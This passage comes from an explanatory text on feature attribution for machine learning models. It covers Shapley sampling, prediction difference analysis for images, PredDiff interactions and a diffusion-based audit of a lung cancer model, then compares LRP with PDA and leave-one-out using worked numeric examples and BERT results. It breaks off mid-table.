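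Splitting interactions equally between features is still a choice, and it hides whether a feature affected the prediction alone or with others. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) uses the prediction difference again, but calculates interactions as well as scores for single features.

### Sampling instead of trying every set

The number of sets doubles with every extra feature. Four features have 16 sets, but 30 have over a billion. The 2010 paper gets around this with an equivalent definition of the Shapley value. If the features become known one after another, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when its turn comes, taken over all possible orders. A random sample of orders is enough to estimate an average, so the method repeats these steps for each feature:

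1. Choose a random order of the features and a random second input.
2. Build a mixed input that takes the features before Aᵢ in the order from x, and all the others from the second input.
3. Build another mixed input that also takes Aᵢ from x.
4. Run the model on both and record how much the change in Aᵢ changed the prediction.

For example, let x = (0, 0, 1, 0), let the second input be (1, 1, 1, 0), and let A₃ be the only feature before A₁. The mixed inputs are (1, 1, 1, 0), which belongs to class 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which doesn't. This sample contributes −1 to the score of A₁. Many other samples contribute 0, and the average approaches −1/6.

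Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that about 65,000 samples per feature are enough, even in the worst case, for 99% of the scores to be within 0.01 of their true values. This number doesn't depend on the number of features. In their experiments, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error. On a laptop, most explanations for their 23 data sets took less than a minute, but with one type of classifier, an explanation took more than an hour for a heart-rhythm data set with 279 features. Their 2013 paper reduces the work by taking more samples for the features whose scores are still uncertain.

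Sampling is better at reducing computation than at avoiding unrealistic inputs. The 2010 method treats all values of a feature as equally likely, regardless of how often each occurs. The 2013 version accounts for these frequencies but still assumes that the features are independent. Both can therefore run the model on combinations that never occur, like the patient with two incompatible temperatures, and they replace many features at once instead of only one.

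*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this approach to a wide variety of explanation methods, and the widely used SHAP methods also compute Shapley values. The amount of computation is still a problem for images, though. Each sample takes two runs of the model, so at a thousand samples per input, a small picture with 30,000 inputs would need 60 million runs.

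## PDA for images and deep networks

In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) write that removing every possible set of pixels would be ideal but is clearly unfeasible. Their method, published in its final form in 2017, instead removes one square patch of pixels at a time and fills the gap with pixel values that fit the surroundings.

### Sliding a patch across the image

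The algorithm uses an inner patch of k × k pixels inside an outer patch of l × l pixels. The usual settings are k = 10 and l = 14, with 10 samples per patch. Zintgraf and colleagues use these steps:

1. Run the network on the original picture and record the probability of the chosen class.
2. Choose an inner patch and the outer patch around it.
3. Draw random replacements for the inner patch that are likely given the border, which is the part of the outer patch around it. Run the network with each replacement in place and average the class probabilities.
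4. Calculate the weight of evidence from the original and the average probability, and credit it to every pixel in the inner patch.
5. Move on by one pixel and repeat until the patch has been everywhere. Each pixel's score is its average over all the patches that contained it.

Away from the image's edges, every pixel lies in 100 patches, and averaging their scores smooths the heatmap. Suppose the network used only one pixel, and every patch containing it got the same score. The pixel next to it lies in 90 of those patches, so it would get 90% of the first pixel's score, and a pixel five columns away would get half. The heatmap would show a blurred square 19 pixels wide.

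### Filling the gap

The replacements come from a multivariate normal distribution, or Gaussian, which describes a group of numbers by their averages and by how strongly each pair varies together. An outer patch in three colours contains 588 numbers, 300 in the inner patch and 288 in the border. In the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated the Gaussian from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. They use the same Gaussian at every position because they assume that a pixel's relation to its neighbours doesn't depend on its position in the picture.

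For example, two neighbouring pixels might each have a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. If one has a brightness of 0.9, the Gaussian predicts 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86 for the other, with a standard deviation of only 0.09. Marginal sampling does not use the neighbour's value, so its replacements vary around 0.5. For whole patches, Zintgraf and colleagues implement marginal sampling by copying the patch at the same position from other photographs.

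Marginal and conditional sampling give very different results for a patch of clear blue sky. Marginal sampling might replace the patch with part of a dog, and if the prediction changed, the sky would get a high score because of the dog. Conditional sampling fills the gap with more sky, so the prediction hardly changes. A patch scores highly under conditional sampling only if the network uses it and it can't be predicted well from its neighbours.

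Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal and conditional sampling on GoogLeNet, using pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone. Marginal sampling gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, while the conditional heatmaps concentrated more on the object. The conditional heatmaps look better, but as with the pasted dog, the network may have relied on the background. Conditional sampling could hide this, because each patch of sky is predictable from the sky around it. But in a picture of a balloon, the conditional heatmap for AlexNet, an older image network, still gave weight to the sky.

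The conditioning is also limited. The border is only two pixels wide, and a Gaussian can continue a colour across the gap but probably can't restore a missing eye. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the Gaussian as a simple inpainting model that stands in for the unknown true distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to reduce the scores of predictable pixels further but to need more computation.

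### Choosing the patch size

Zintgraf and colleagues expected that removing a single pixel would have no effect, since a network with thousands of input pixels should be robust to losing one, but it had a measurable effect on AlexNet. In the 2016 version, the top 5% of single-pixel scores traced the outlines of objects, perhaps because pixels at an edge are harder to predict from their neighbours. But with such small patches, the pattern of pixels counting for and against the class was hard to interpret.

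Larger patches make the signs easier to interpret, but they also blur the heatmap. Zintgraf and colleagues chose k = 10 for ImageNet because it balanced sharpness and smoothness well. They also found that the heatmap for a large patch is not simply an average of the heatmaps for smaller ones. We would expect this if pixels can replace each other. Removing one pixel of an eye may barely change the prediction, even if removing the whole eye changes it a lot.

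### Looking inside the network

The same procedure can explain the activation of a hidden neuron. An activation isn't a probability and has no odds, so Zintgraf and colleagues use the activation difference, which is the neuron's activation with a feature known minus its average activation with the feature unknown.

For example, the neuron h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 3 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. If x₁ is unknown but equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the activation is 0, 1 or 3, which averages about 1.33. The activation difference for x₁ is therefore about 1.67. The formula also applies when the unknown feature is a hidden neuron and the output is a later neuron, but this requires a distribution for the hidden activations.

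In a convolutional layer, the neurons that share the same weights form a feature map. Zintgraf and colleagues calculated a heatmap for every neuron in a feature map and averaged the heatmaps. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, one feature map responded mostly to the eyes of animals and another mostly to the background. They inferred this from patterns across a few pictures, so these descriptions are best treated as hypotheses.

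Activation differences can also be used to explain a logit instead of a probability. If a network gives one kind of elephant a logit of 5 and another kind a logit of 4, and all other classes are negligible, the first kind has a probability of 73%.

- Without the trunk, both logits fall by 2. The activation difference is 2 for each kind, but the probability stays at 73%, so the weight of evidence is 0.
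- Without the ears, only the first logit falls by 2. The activation difference is again 2, but the probability drops to 27%, and the weight of evidence is 2.9 bits.

PDA can show the evidence for a class on its own when applied to the logit, or the features that distinguish it from competing classes when applied to the probability. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two using a picture for which AlexNet's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The heatmaps for the three classes looked similar before the softmax but differed after it, where the ears were the crucial feature.

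### The cost and the brain scans

A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions for a patch of 10 × 10, so 10 samples at each position require about 462,000 runs. On a graphics processor, this took 20 minutes per picture for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG-16. The 2016 version used 20 samples and took half an hour, one hour and five hours, respectively. Zintgraf and colleagues later reduced the number to 10 because using more made no significant difference.

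They also applied the method to the brain scans of HIV patients mentioned at the start. The scans measured how freely water moves in different directions through the tissue, a measure that is sensitive to small-scale damage. The classifier was a logistic regression, a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. With k = 3 and l = 7, computing one explanation took about half an hour on an ordinary processor.

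For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues plotted the weights of the logistic regression, a common practice in neuroscience. The weights looked noisier than the PDA heatmaps, and they are the same for every patient, whereas PDA gives each patient a separate heatmap. Because the classifier was so simple, they could also have checked the PDA scores against the standard calculation for linear models, which would have been more informative. Instead, they judged the heatmaps by eye, as they did for photographs. They included 34 randomly chosen photographs in an appendix, which makes it less likely that the examples in the main text were unusually good.

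### Regions instead of squares

Square patches do not follow the shapes of objects. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, criticise PDA for scattering scores within objects and spreading them into the background. Their method divides the image into superpixels (groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) five times, with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 regions, because the right region size depends on the size of the object.

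The method fills one region at a time with colours typical of the picture's outer edge, which is usually background. After each fill, it runs the network once, records the prediction difference and sets negative differences to zero. The final result averages the five heatmaps. This takes only 62 runs, or about five seconds with GoogLeNet.

In a picture of two dogs, erasing the Samoyed reduced the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog had little effect. Seo and colleagues also selected 100 ImageNet pictures, each showing a single object on a white background, and measured how well the heatmaps matched the object. Their method did better overall than the others they tested.

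That test suits the method unusually well, because a white border provides the perfect filling and superpixels tend to follow an object's outline whatever the network is doing. Seo and colleagues call their explanations "visually pleasing" in the title and expect this quality to increase users' trust, but they hadn't yet tested this on users. More trust would be harmful if the heatmap were wrong.

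### Contextual PDA and saturation

Better regions don't solve saturation. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed one zebra's head or part of its body from a picture of two zebras and tested five image networks. The probability of "zebra" barely changed. The largest change was in DenseNet, from 0.9805 to 0.9900. Using logits instead of probabilities didn't always help, so the softmax was not the only cause.

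Gu and Tresp's contextual PDA reverses the experiment by keeping one feature and removing everything else. The difference between the full prediction and the prediction from that feature alone is the relevance of its context, which the method divides equally among the other features. A feature's score is the sum of the shares it receives. The higher the prediction from a feature alone, the smaller the shares it gives the others, so the ranking is the same as scoring each feature by the prediction it produces alone.

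One example is a model that outputs the largest of its three inputs, which are 1, 1 and 0. PDA scores all three inputs 0, because removing any one of them leaves the output at 1. Contextual PDA scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, if unknown inputs count as 0.

But the reversal creates the opposite problem when features matter only in combination. Take a model that outputs 1 only if the first two inputs are both 1, and ignores the third. No input produces anything alone, so contextual PDA gives all three the same score, including the one that the model ignores:

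| Input | Either is enough: PDA | Either is enough: contextual | Both needed: PDA | Both needed: contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For photographs, Gu and Tresp cut out a patch, enlarge it to the size of a full picture and run the network on that, without filling in the missing context. This works only if the network can recognise an enlarged fragment, and they warn against using it on networks trained on centred objects, such as handwritten digits. They found that a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, moved five pixels at a time, worked well. An explanation for VGG-16 took 43 seconds, compared with 87 minutes for PDA in the same test.

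To compare accuracy, they covered the spot that each method scored highest in each of 1,000 pictures with a 9 × 9 patch of average colour. The log-odds of the class fell further with contextual PDA's spots than with PDA's. This is surprising, since PDA had already measured nearly the same thing for every patch. The smoothing or the different filling may have moved PDA's highest score away from the most sensitive spot. Covering a single spot can't show whether contextual PDA handles saturation well, because no single spot makes much difference in a saturated network.

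### PredDiff and interaction scores

PredDiff (Blücher et al., 2021) addresses saturation by measuring interactions directly. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves in general that a prediction difference includes the removed feature's interactions in full, as the four-feature example showed. We therefore can't tell from the score alone how much of the effect depends on other features.

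For two features, PredDiff also calculates the prediction difference with both unknown and subtracts the two individual differences. The remainder is the joint effect. Blücher and colleagues apply this to the same "1 OR 1" problem that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used against the 2008 method. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the results are:

| X, Y | X unknown | Y unknown | Both unknown | Joint effect |
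|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the joint effect shows that the inputs matter together, though neither matters alone. PredDiff can also add the joint effect to each individual score, which Blücher and colleagues call shielding. The sum is the effect of one feature when the other is already unknown. In the first row, each input then gets 0.25, the overlap is −0.25, and the total is still 0.25.

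Joint effects can be hard to interpret. Blücher and colleagues point out that OR, AND and exclusive OR all have the same pattern of joint effects up to a constant factor. Scoring pairs is also not enough when any one of three features can produce the output by itself. With "1 OR 1 OR 1", removing any two inputs leaves the result unchanged, so all the individual and pairwise scores are 0. Images may contain even more redundant features, such as the many stripes of a zebra.

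Users can keep PredDiff's computation manageable by choosing which interactions to measure. For handwritten digits, Blücher and colleagues divided each picture into about 50 superpixels and drew 600 replacements from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can generate images. They measured interactions only with the highest-scoring superpixel. For classifiers, they use the information difference instead of the weight of evidence because it gives two features that don't interact a joint effect of 0, provided that their replacements are independent.

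The digit heatmaps look reasonable. For example, they highlight the white space that distinguishes a 4. On health records of 14,407 people, PredDiff and an established SHAP method agreed on the three most important features for predicting mortality, though not on their order. This agreement is reassuring, but the methods are closely related and could share the same errors.

### Filling gaps with generative models

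Recent generative models can fill gaps much more realistically than a Gaussian. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) used one to examine Sybil, a network that estimates lung cancer risk from a CT scan. They don't call their method PDA, but it also removes part of the input and measures the change in the output. The parts they remove are lung nodules, small growths that may or may not be cancerous. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, replaces each nodule with healthy tissue.

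Sobieski and colleagues run Sybil with every combination of nodules present or removed, then calculate Shapley values and pairwise interactions from the resulting logits. A scan with five nodules needs only 32 runs, so choosing a few meaningful features makes it possible to try every combination.

To test whether the filling looked realistic, Sobieski and colleagues asked two radiologists to tell 20 pieces of real healthy tissue from 20 generated ones. The radiologists were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. With so few pieces, the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell them apart, and a network may respond to traces that people can't see. The researchers partly addressed this by refilling random parts of the lung. Sybil's output hardly changed, so it was not simply reacting to generated tissue.

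They also report that individual effects and pairwise interactions reproduce Sybil's output almost perfectly. But for scans with one or two nodules, a match is guaranteed because there are as many coefficients as combinations of nodules, so only scans with three or more can test the claim.

In one cancer case, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, but the nodules counted as evidence against cancer, their interaction cancelled this out, and the prediction came almost entirely from the background. In another case, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the patient's chest. A heatmap could have drawn attention to the electrodes, but replacing them and running Sybil again gives more direct evidence that they raised the prediction.

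### The dispute over sampling

Realistic filling matters because a model may behave strangely on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Gu and Tresp warn that a replaced patch can introduce misleading evidence, which marginal sampling makes more likely. Blücher and colleagues add that ignoring the links between features makes explanations easy to attack. Someone could build a model that uses a forbidden feature on real inputs but detects unnatural inputs and doesn't use the feature on them.

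However, conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. An experiment in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* had three features that determined the output and a fourth that was irrelevant but strongly correlated with them. When each feature was scored by the information it gave on its own, the irrelevant one scored about as high as the others, because knowing its value made it possible to guess theirs.

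This error can't happen when PDA removes a single feature. If the model doesn't use that feature, every replacement value gives the original prediction. The weighted average of these predictions therefore equals the original, and the prediction difference is exactly 0, even if the sampling model is poor. The error can occur only when other features are unknown at the same time.

The example of the patient with two temperature readings shows the difference. Suppose the model outputs 1 if the Celsius value indicates a fever and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that half of all patients, including this one, have a fever.

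- With both readings unknown, the average prediction is 0.5.
- With only the Fahrenheit value known, conditional sampling can work out the Celsius value, so the prediction rises to 1. Fahrenheit gets a credit of 0.5, although the model never reads it.
- With Celsius known as well, removing Fahrenheit changes nothing, so PDA gives it 0.

Shapley values average over both orders and give each reading 0.25, while PDA with conditional sampling gives both 0. Blücher and colleagues found the same contrast with correlated features. They consider PredDiff more reliable for this reason, since a nonzero score must then come from the model. This is reasonable, because with a single removed feature, conditional sampling can miss a feature that the model uses, as it does with Celsius, but it can't give a nonzero score to a feature that the model doesn't use.

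Because PDA scores each patch as a whole, pixels the network doesn't use also receive relevance when they are in the same patch as a pixel it does use. This also happens with marginal sampling. A patch in which the network uses no pixels still gets 0.

PredDiff's interaction scores involve a similar compromise. When PredDiff measures the individual effects within a pair, it samples each feature without conditioning on the other. In the temperature example, this correctly gives 0.5 to Celsius and 0 to Fahrenheit, with no joint effect, but it requires running the model on patients whose two readings disagree.

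Conditional sampling also remains difficult. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software package for Shapley values and interactions, offers both kinds of sampling and describes estimating the conditional distribution as challenging. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a simple approximation that finds the training examples most similar to the input on the known features and copies their values for the unknown ones. Blücher and colleagues report results for both kinds of sampling, so readers can at least see how much the explanation depends on the choice.

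## Why the two methods score the same prediction differently

LRP and PDA can disagree even about a linear model, which is simple enough to understand without either method. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

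LRP and PDA disagree partly because LRP usually explains a logit and PDA a probability. In the examples below, both explain the raw output, so the remaining differences come from the methods themselves.

### A linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

LRP-0 gives feature i a score of wᵢxᵢ, and the bias keeps b. PDA averages over other values of xᵢ, which affects only the term wᵢxᵢ, so its score is

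- wᵢ × (xᵢ − the mean of xᵢ) with marginal sampling
- wᵢ × (xᵢ − the expected xᵢ given the other features) with conditional sampling

Suppose a model adds 2 points to a patient's risk score for every degree Celsius of body temperature, and the average temperature is 37 degrees. For a patient at 39 degrees, LRP-0 gives temperature a score of 78, and PDA with marginal sampling gives it 4. If the patient's fast pulse suggests a temperature of 38.5, PDA with conditional sampling gives temperature a score of 1.

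The two methods can even give the same feature scores with opposite signs. For a temperature of 36.5 degrees, LRP-0 gives 73 and marginal sampling gives −1. Both are correct, because the temperature term adds 73 points to the sum, which is one point less than it would add at an average temperature.

LRP-0 scores also depend on the units of temperature. If the hospital switched to Fahrenheit and adjusted the weight and the bias to match, every prediction and every PDA score would stay the same, but the LRP-0 score of 78 would rise to about 114 because the Fahrenheit scale has a different zero.

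The scores coincide under fairly simple conditions:

- LRP-0 agrees with marginal sampling if the feature's mean is 0, which is the case after the common preprocessing step of subtracting the mean.
- Marginal and conditional sampling agree if the features are independent. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* proves this for models in general. For linear models, it also proves that marginal sampling is equivalent to setting the feature to its mean.
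- LRP-0 agrees with leave-one-out if removing a feature means setting it to 0.

In the same paper's four-feature experiment, the scores for removing one feature became small when the correlation between the features reached 0.9, because the other three carried much of the same information. If a linear term has a weight of 2, and all four features have a value of 1, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, marginal sampling gives a score of 2. Conditional sampling gives 0.5 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.9.

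### The two-input network

The network we used to illustrate the LRP rules computes y = 2h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). Its output is 3 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. To apply PDA, we also need the other values the inputs could have had. Suppose x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- With x₁ unknown, the output is 2 or 3, which averages 2.5. The score for x₁ is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.
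- With x₂ unknown, the output is 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. The score for x₂ is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

If x₁ is always twice x₂, each input determines the other. Conditional sampling then replaces each input with the value it already had, so both inputs get a score of 0.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out, set to zero | 1 | 3 | 4 |
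| PDA, marginal sampling | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| PDA, conditional sampling, x₁ = 2x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LRP-0 and leave-one-out score x₁ differently because the output stops rising before x₁ reaches its actual value of 2. With x₂ at 1, the output rises from 2 to 3 as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 3 because h₂ switches on and cancels any further increase. LRP-0 multiplies the input by the slope at x₁ = 2, where the slope is 0. Leave-one-out compares the output at x₁ = 2 with the output at x₁ = 0, so it includes the rise from 2 to 3.

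The α = 1 score of 2 for x₁ makes sense only as a share of the 3. It can't be the effect of removing x₁, because changing x₁ can lower the output by at most 1 as long as x₁ stays nonnegative.

Only the two LRP rows add up to the output. The leave-one-out scores add up to 4 because the inputs interact. With both inputs starting at zero, setting x₁ alone gives an output of 0, setting x₂ alone gives 2, and setting both gives 3. The extra 1 requires both inputs, so leave-one-out counts it twice, once when each input is removed.

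PDA with marginal sampling has the same problem. If the two inputs vary independently, the average output with both unknown is 1.25, which is 1.75 below the actual output, but the two PDA scores add up to 2. Their sum would equal the difference in output if each input had a separate effect. LRP avoids counting the extra 1 twice, but which input gets it depends on the LRP rule.

### When either input is enough

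The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) adds its inputs but never outputs more than 1. For inputs that aren't negative, two small ReLU networks both compute it:

- Network A: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- Network B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. The output is saturated, meaning that it stays at 1 when either input alone is set to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives both inputs a score of 0 in both networks, and so does PDA if each input can only be 0 or 1.

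LRP with α = 1 gives different scores for the two networks if we count biases as contributors:

- In network A, the hidden neuron has a sum of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so ReLU turns it off. The output consists entirely of the bias of 1, which takes all the relevance. The inputs get 0.
- In network B, the hidden neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and the second counts negatively. The α = 1 rule ignores it and gives the whole relevance of 1 to the first neuron, which passes 0.5 to each input.

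| Method | Each input in A | Each input in B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

LRP can therefore handle saturation in some networks, but we can't rely on it to do so. In network A, the only route from the inputs to the output goes through an inactive neuron, so none of these rules can give the inputs any relevance.

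Leave-one-out shares a weakness with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, to which Covert and colleagues trace explanation by removal. Mill's method identifies a cause by comparing a case where a factor is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. If two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, and either stone would have broken it, this comparison finds that neither throw made a difference.

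### Implementation invariance

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however differently they are built. Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks identical scores. PDA meets this requirement if the replacement values are the same for both networks, because it uses only their outputs. LRP with α = 1 does not meet it, because it gives different scores to networks A and B, which are functionally equivalent.

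The paper explains the failure by comparing LRP with gradients. If an input g affects a hidden value h, which affects the output f, the chain rule says that

∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h × ∂h/∂g

When the chain rule combines slopes across layers, the hidden values cancel, so the result doesn't depend on which hidden values the network used. LRP replaces these slopes with ratios between whole quantities, and such ratios don't generally obey the chain rule.

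However, LRP-0 is an exception on ReLU networks when the bias is included in the denominator. It then equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function and its input, so it gives the same scores for networks A and B. Without the bias in the denominator, it would give each input 0.5 in network B and divide zero by zero in network A. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation-invariant under its "standard rules", but this is too broad, because the α = 1 rule is standard for image networks and is not implementation-invariant.

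*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates the problem in VGG-19, an image network. The researchers used a version of the network in which some regions of the picture had no connection to the output being explained. They then added a layer with two extra neurons whose contributions cancelled in the next layer, so the network still computed the same function. One of these neurons collected positive signals from the disconnected regions. With α = 1, LRP moved nearly all of its attribution to those regions, which could not have affected the output.

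We can reproduce this in the two-input network by adding a third input, x₃ = 1, and two neurons that each multiply it by 1,000. The output adds one neuron's activation and subtracts the other's, so x₃ has no effect. The output now receives contributions of 6, −3, 1,000 and −1,000. The α = 1 rule gives 1,000/1,006 of the relevance to x₃, or about 2.98 out of 3. PDA and LRP-0 both give x₃ a score of 0.

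Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a perfect pair of neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how often this problem occurs in practice. But it does show that a large score under α = 1 doesn't prove that a feature affected the output.

One remedy, called canonisation, is to convert networks to a standard form before explaining them, for example by merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer. Canonisation makes explanations more consistent by choosing one implementation, but the rules themselves are still just as sensitive to the implementation.

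Whether LRP should satisfy implementation invariance depends on what the reader wants to know. Networks A and B reach the same output by different routes, so explanations of how they work internally can reasonably differ. It is much harder to justify different explanations of which features the decision depended on, because those features are the same for both networks.

### The order of multiplication

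The defence is also hard to apply when two implementations differ only in where the brackets go. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives the example of multiplying three numbers, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4. The product is 24 in either order, but AttnLRP's rule for products gives each factor half of the relevance, one multiplication at a time:

- With (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to x₁x₂, which splits into 6 and 6. The scores are 6, 6 and 12.
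- With x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because the product is 0 if any factor is 0. Gradient times input also gives each number 24. These scores don't depend on the brackets, but they add up to 72, three times the output. Halving the relevance at every multiplication makes the scores add up to 24, but they then depend on the brackets. Dividing the 24 equally among all three factors in a single step would avoid both problems and give each factor 8.

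Attention involves the same kind of repeated multiplication. Without the softmax, an attention layer multiplies the queries, keys and values, and it can compute this product as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). The researchers built one network for each order, gave them the same weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits in 14 × 14 pixel images. Both were 85% accurate. Since the networks compute the same function, their AttnLRP scores for each image should have had a correlation of 1, but the average correlation was 0.79.

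They also compared the scores with leave-one-out, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the change in the logit. AttnLRP's average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one, gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. Implementation invariance therefore does not ensure agreement with leave-one-out.

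These correlations with leave-one-out may be less informative than they look. The researchers scaled each picture's scores to add up to 1 before comparing them. If the original total is negative, this reverses every sign, so some of the low or negative averages could come from the scaling. Real transformers also have a softmax between the two multiplications, so the order can't be changed. The experiment shows that the rule for products depends on the implementation, but it doesn't show how much this matters in a language model.

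### Comparing LRP with leave-one-out in BERT

For a more realistic test, the same researchers used BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to classify film reviews from SST and IMDB. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time, then correlated them with the AttnLRP and CP-LRP scores. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it sends no relevance through the softmax.

In the earlier two-token attention example, the output is 3. It would be 0 without the first token and 4 without the second, so leave-one-out scores the tokens 3 and −1. CP-LRP scores them 3 and 0, while AttnLRP scores them 1.91 and −0.21. CP-LRP matches leave-one-out exactly on the first token, but AttnLRP is slightly closer on the second and has the correct sign.

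The researchers also ran deletion tests in both orders, as Achtibat and colleagues did. In the table, a larger gap between the two orders is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
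| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. The researchers suggest that the longer IMDB reviews contain more correlated features. They also write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on deletion metrics, but in their results AttnLRP is only slightly ahead on SST, and CP-LRP is ahead on IMDB.

They attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST to the softmax rule, for two reasons. When all the raw scores are equal, the softmax still produces attention weights above zero, and these can receive relevance that has little to do with the input. The rule also relies on the slope of the softmax at the current raw scores, which may poorly predict what happens when a token is removed.

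Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the softmax. CP-LRP also stops dividing relevance between attention weights and values, and it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. Any of these changes could have improved the correlation.

The researchers switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers to find out which ones mattered. On SST, switching only the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for switching all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule does most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this less well. Switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and switching the first seven raised it to 0.30.

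### Whether leave-one-out should be the standard

The paper treats leave-one-out as the true importance of each token, and LRP as a faster way to approximate it. Leave-one-out is valuable because it comes from an actual experiment on the model, needs no propagation rules and doesn't depend on the implementation. In a linear model, it also agrees with LRP-0.

But saturation makes leave-one-out a questionable standard. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive classification, leave-one-out can give both a score near 0. An LRP rule that divided the credit between them would correlate poorly with leave-one-out, even though its explanation would be more useful.

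The deletion results suggest that this matters in practice. Leave-one-out had a smaller deletion gap than both versions of LRP, and on IMDB its gap was about half as large. This may be because long reviews are repetitive, so the effect of removing one word is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. The IMDB deletion tests also removed tokens in blocks of 16, while leave-one-out masked them one by one. The researchers acknowledge that masking a token may produce an input unlike those the model was trained on.

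A deletion test isn't neutral either, since it favours methods that predict the effect of removing many features in sequence. But the results do show that leave-one-out is not the obvious standard, even among removal experiments. The correlation of 0.22 means that AttnLRP is a poor substitute for running leave-one-out on SST. We can't use it to check whether AttnLRP divided the output correctly, because leave-one-out doesn't divide the output.

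### Which joint effects each method counts

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* offers a way to compare the methods without choosing one of them as the standard. It starts from a baseline input, such as all zeros, and splits the output into

f(x) = f(baseline) + independent effects + joint effects

An independent effect is what one feature adds when all the others are at the baseline. A joint effect is an interaction between features, like the extra 1 in the two-input network.

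The paper's example is a classifier for pictures of study rooms. A book adds 3 to the output, and a book, a desk and a lamp together add another 2. With all three in the picture, the output is 5. Leave-one-out gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These scores add up to 9 because each one includes the full joint effect of 2. Shapley values divide that effect equally among the three objects, which gives the book about 3.67 and the desk and lamp about 0.67 each.

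The same calculation explains the earlier examples, using zeros as the baseline:

| Example | Independent effects | Joint effect | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input network | 0, 2 | 1 | 1, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
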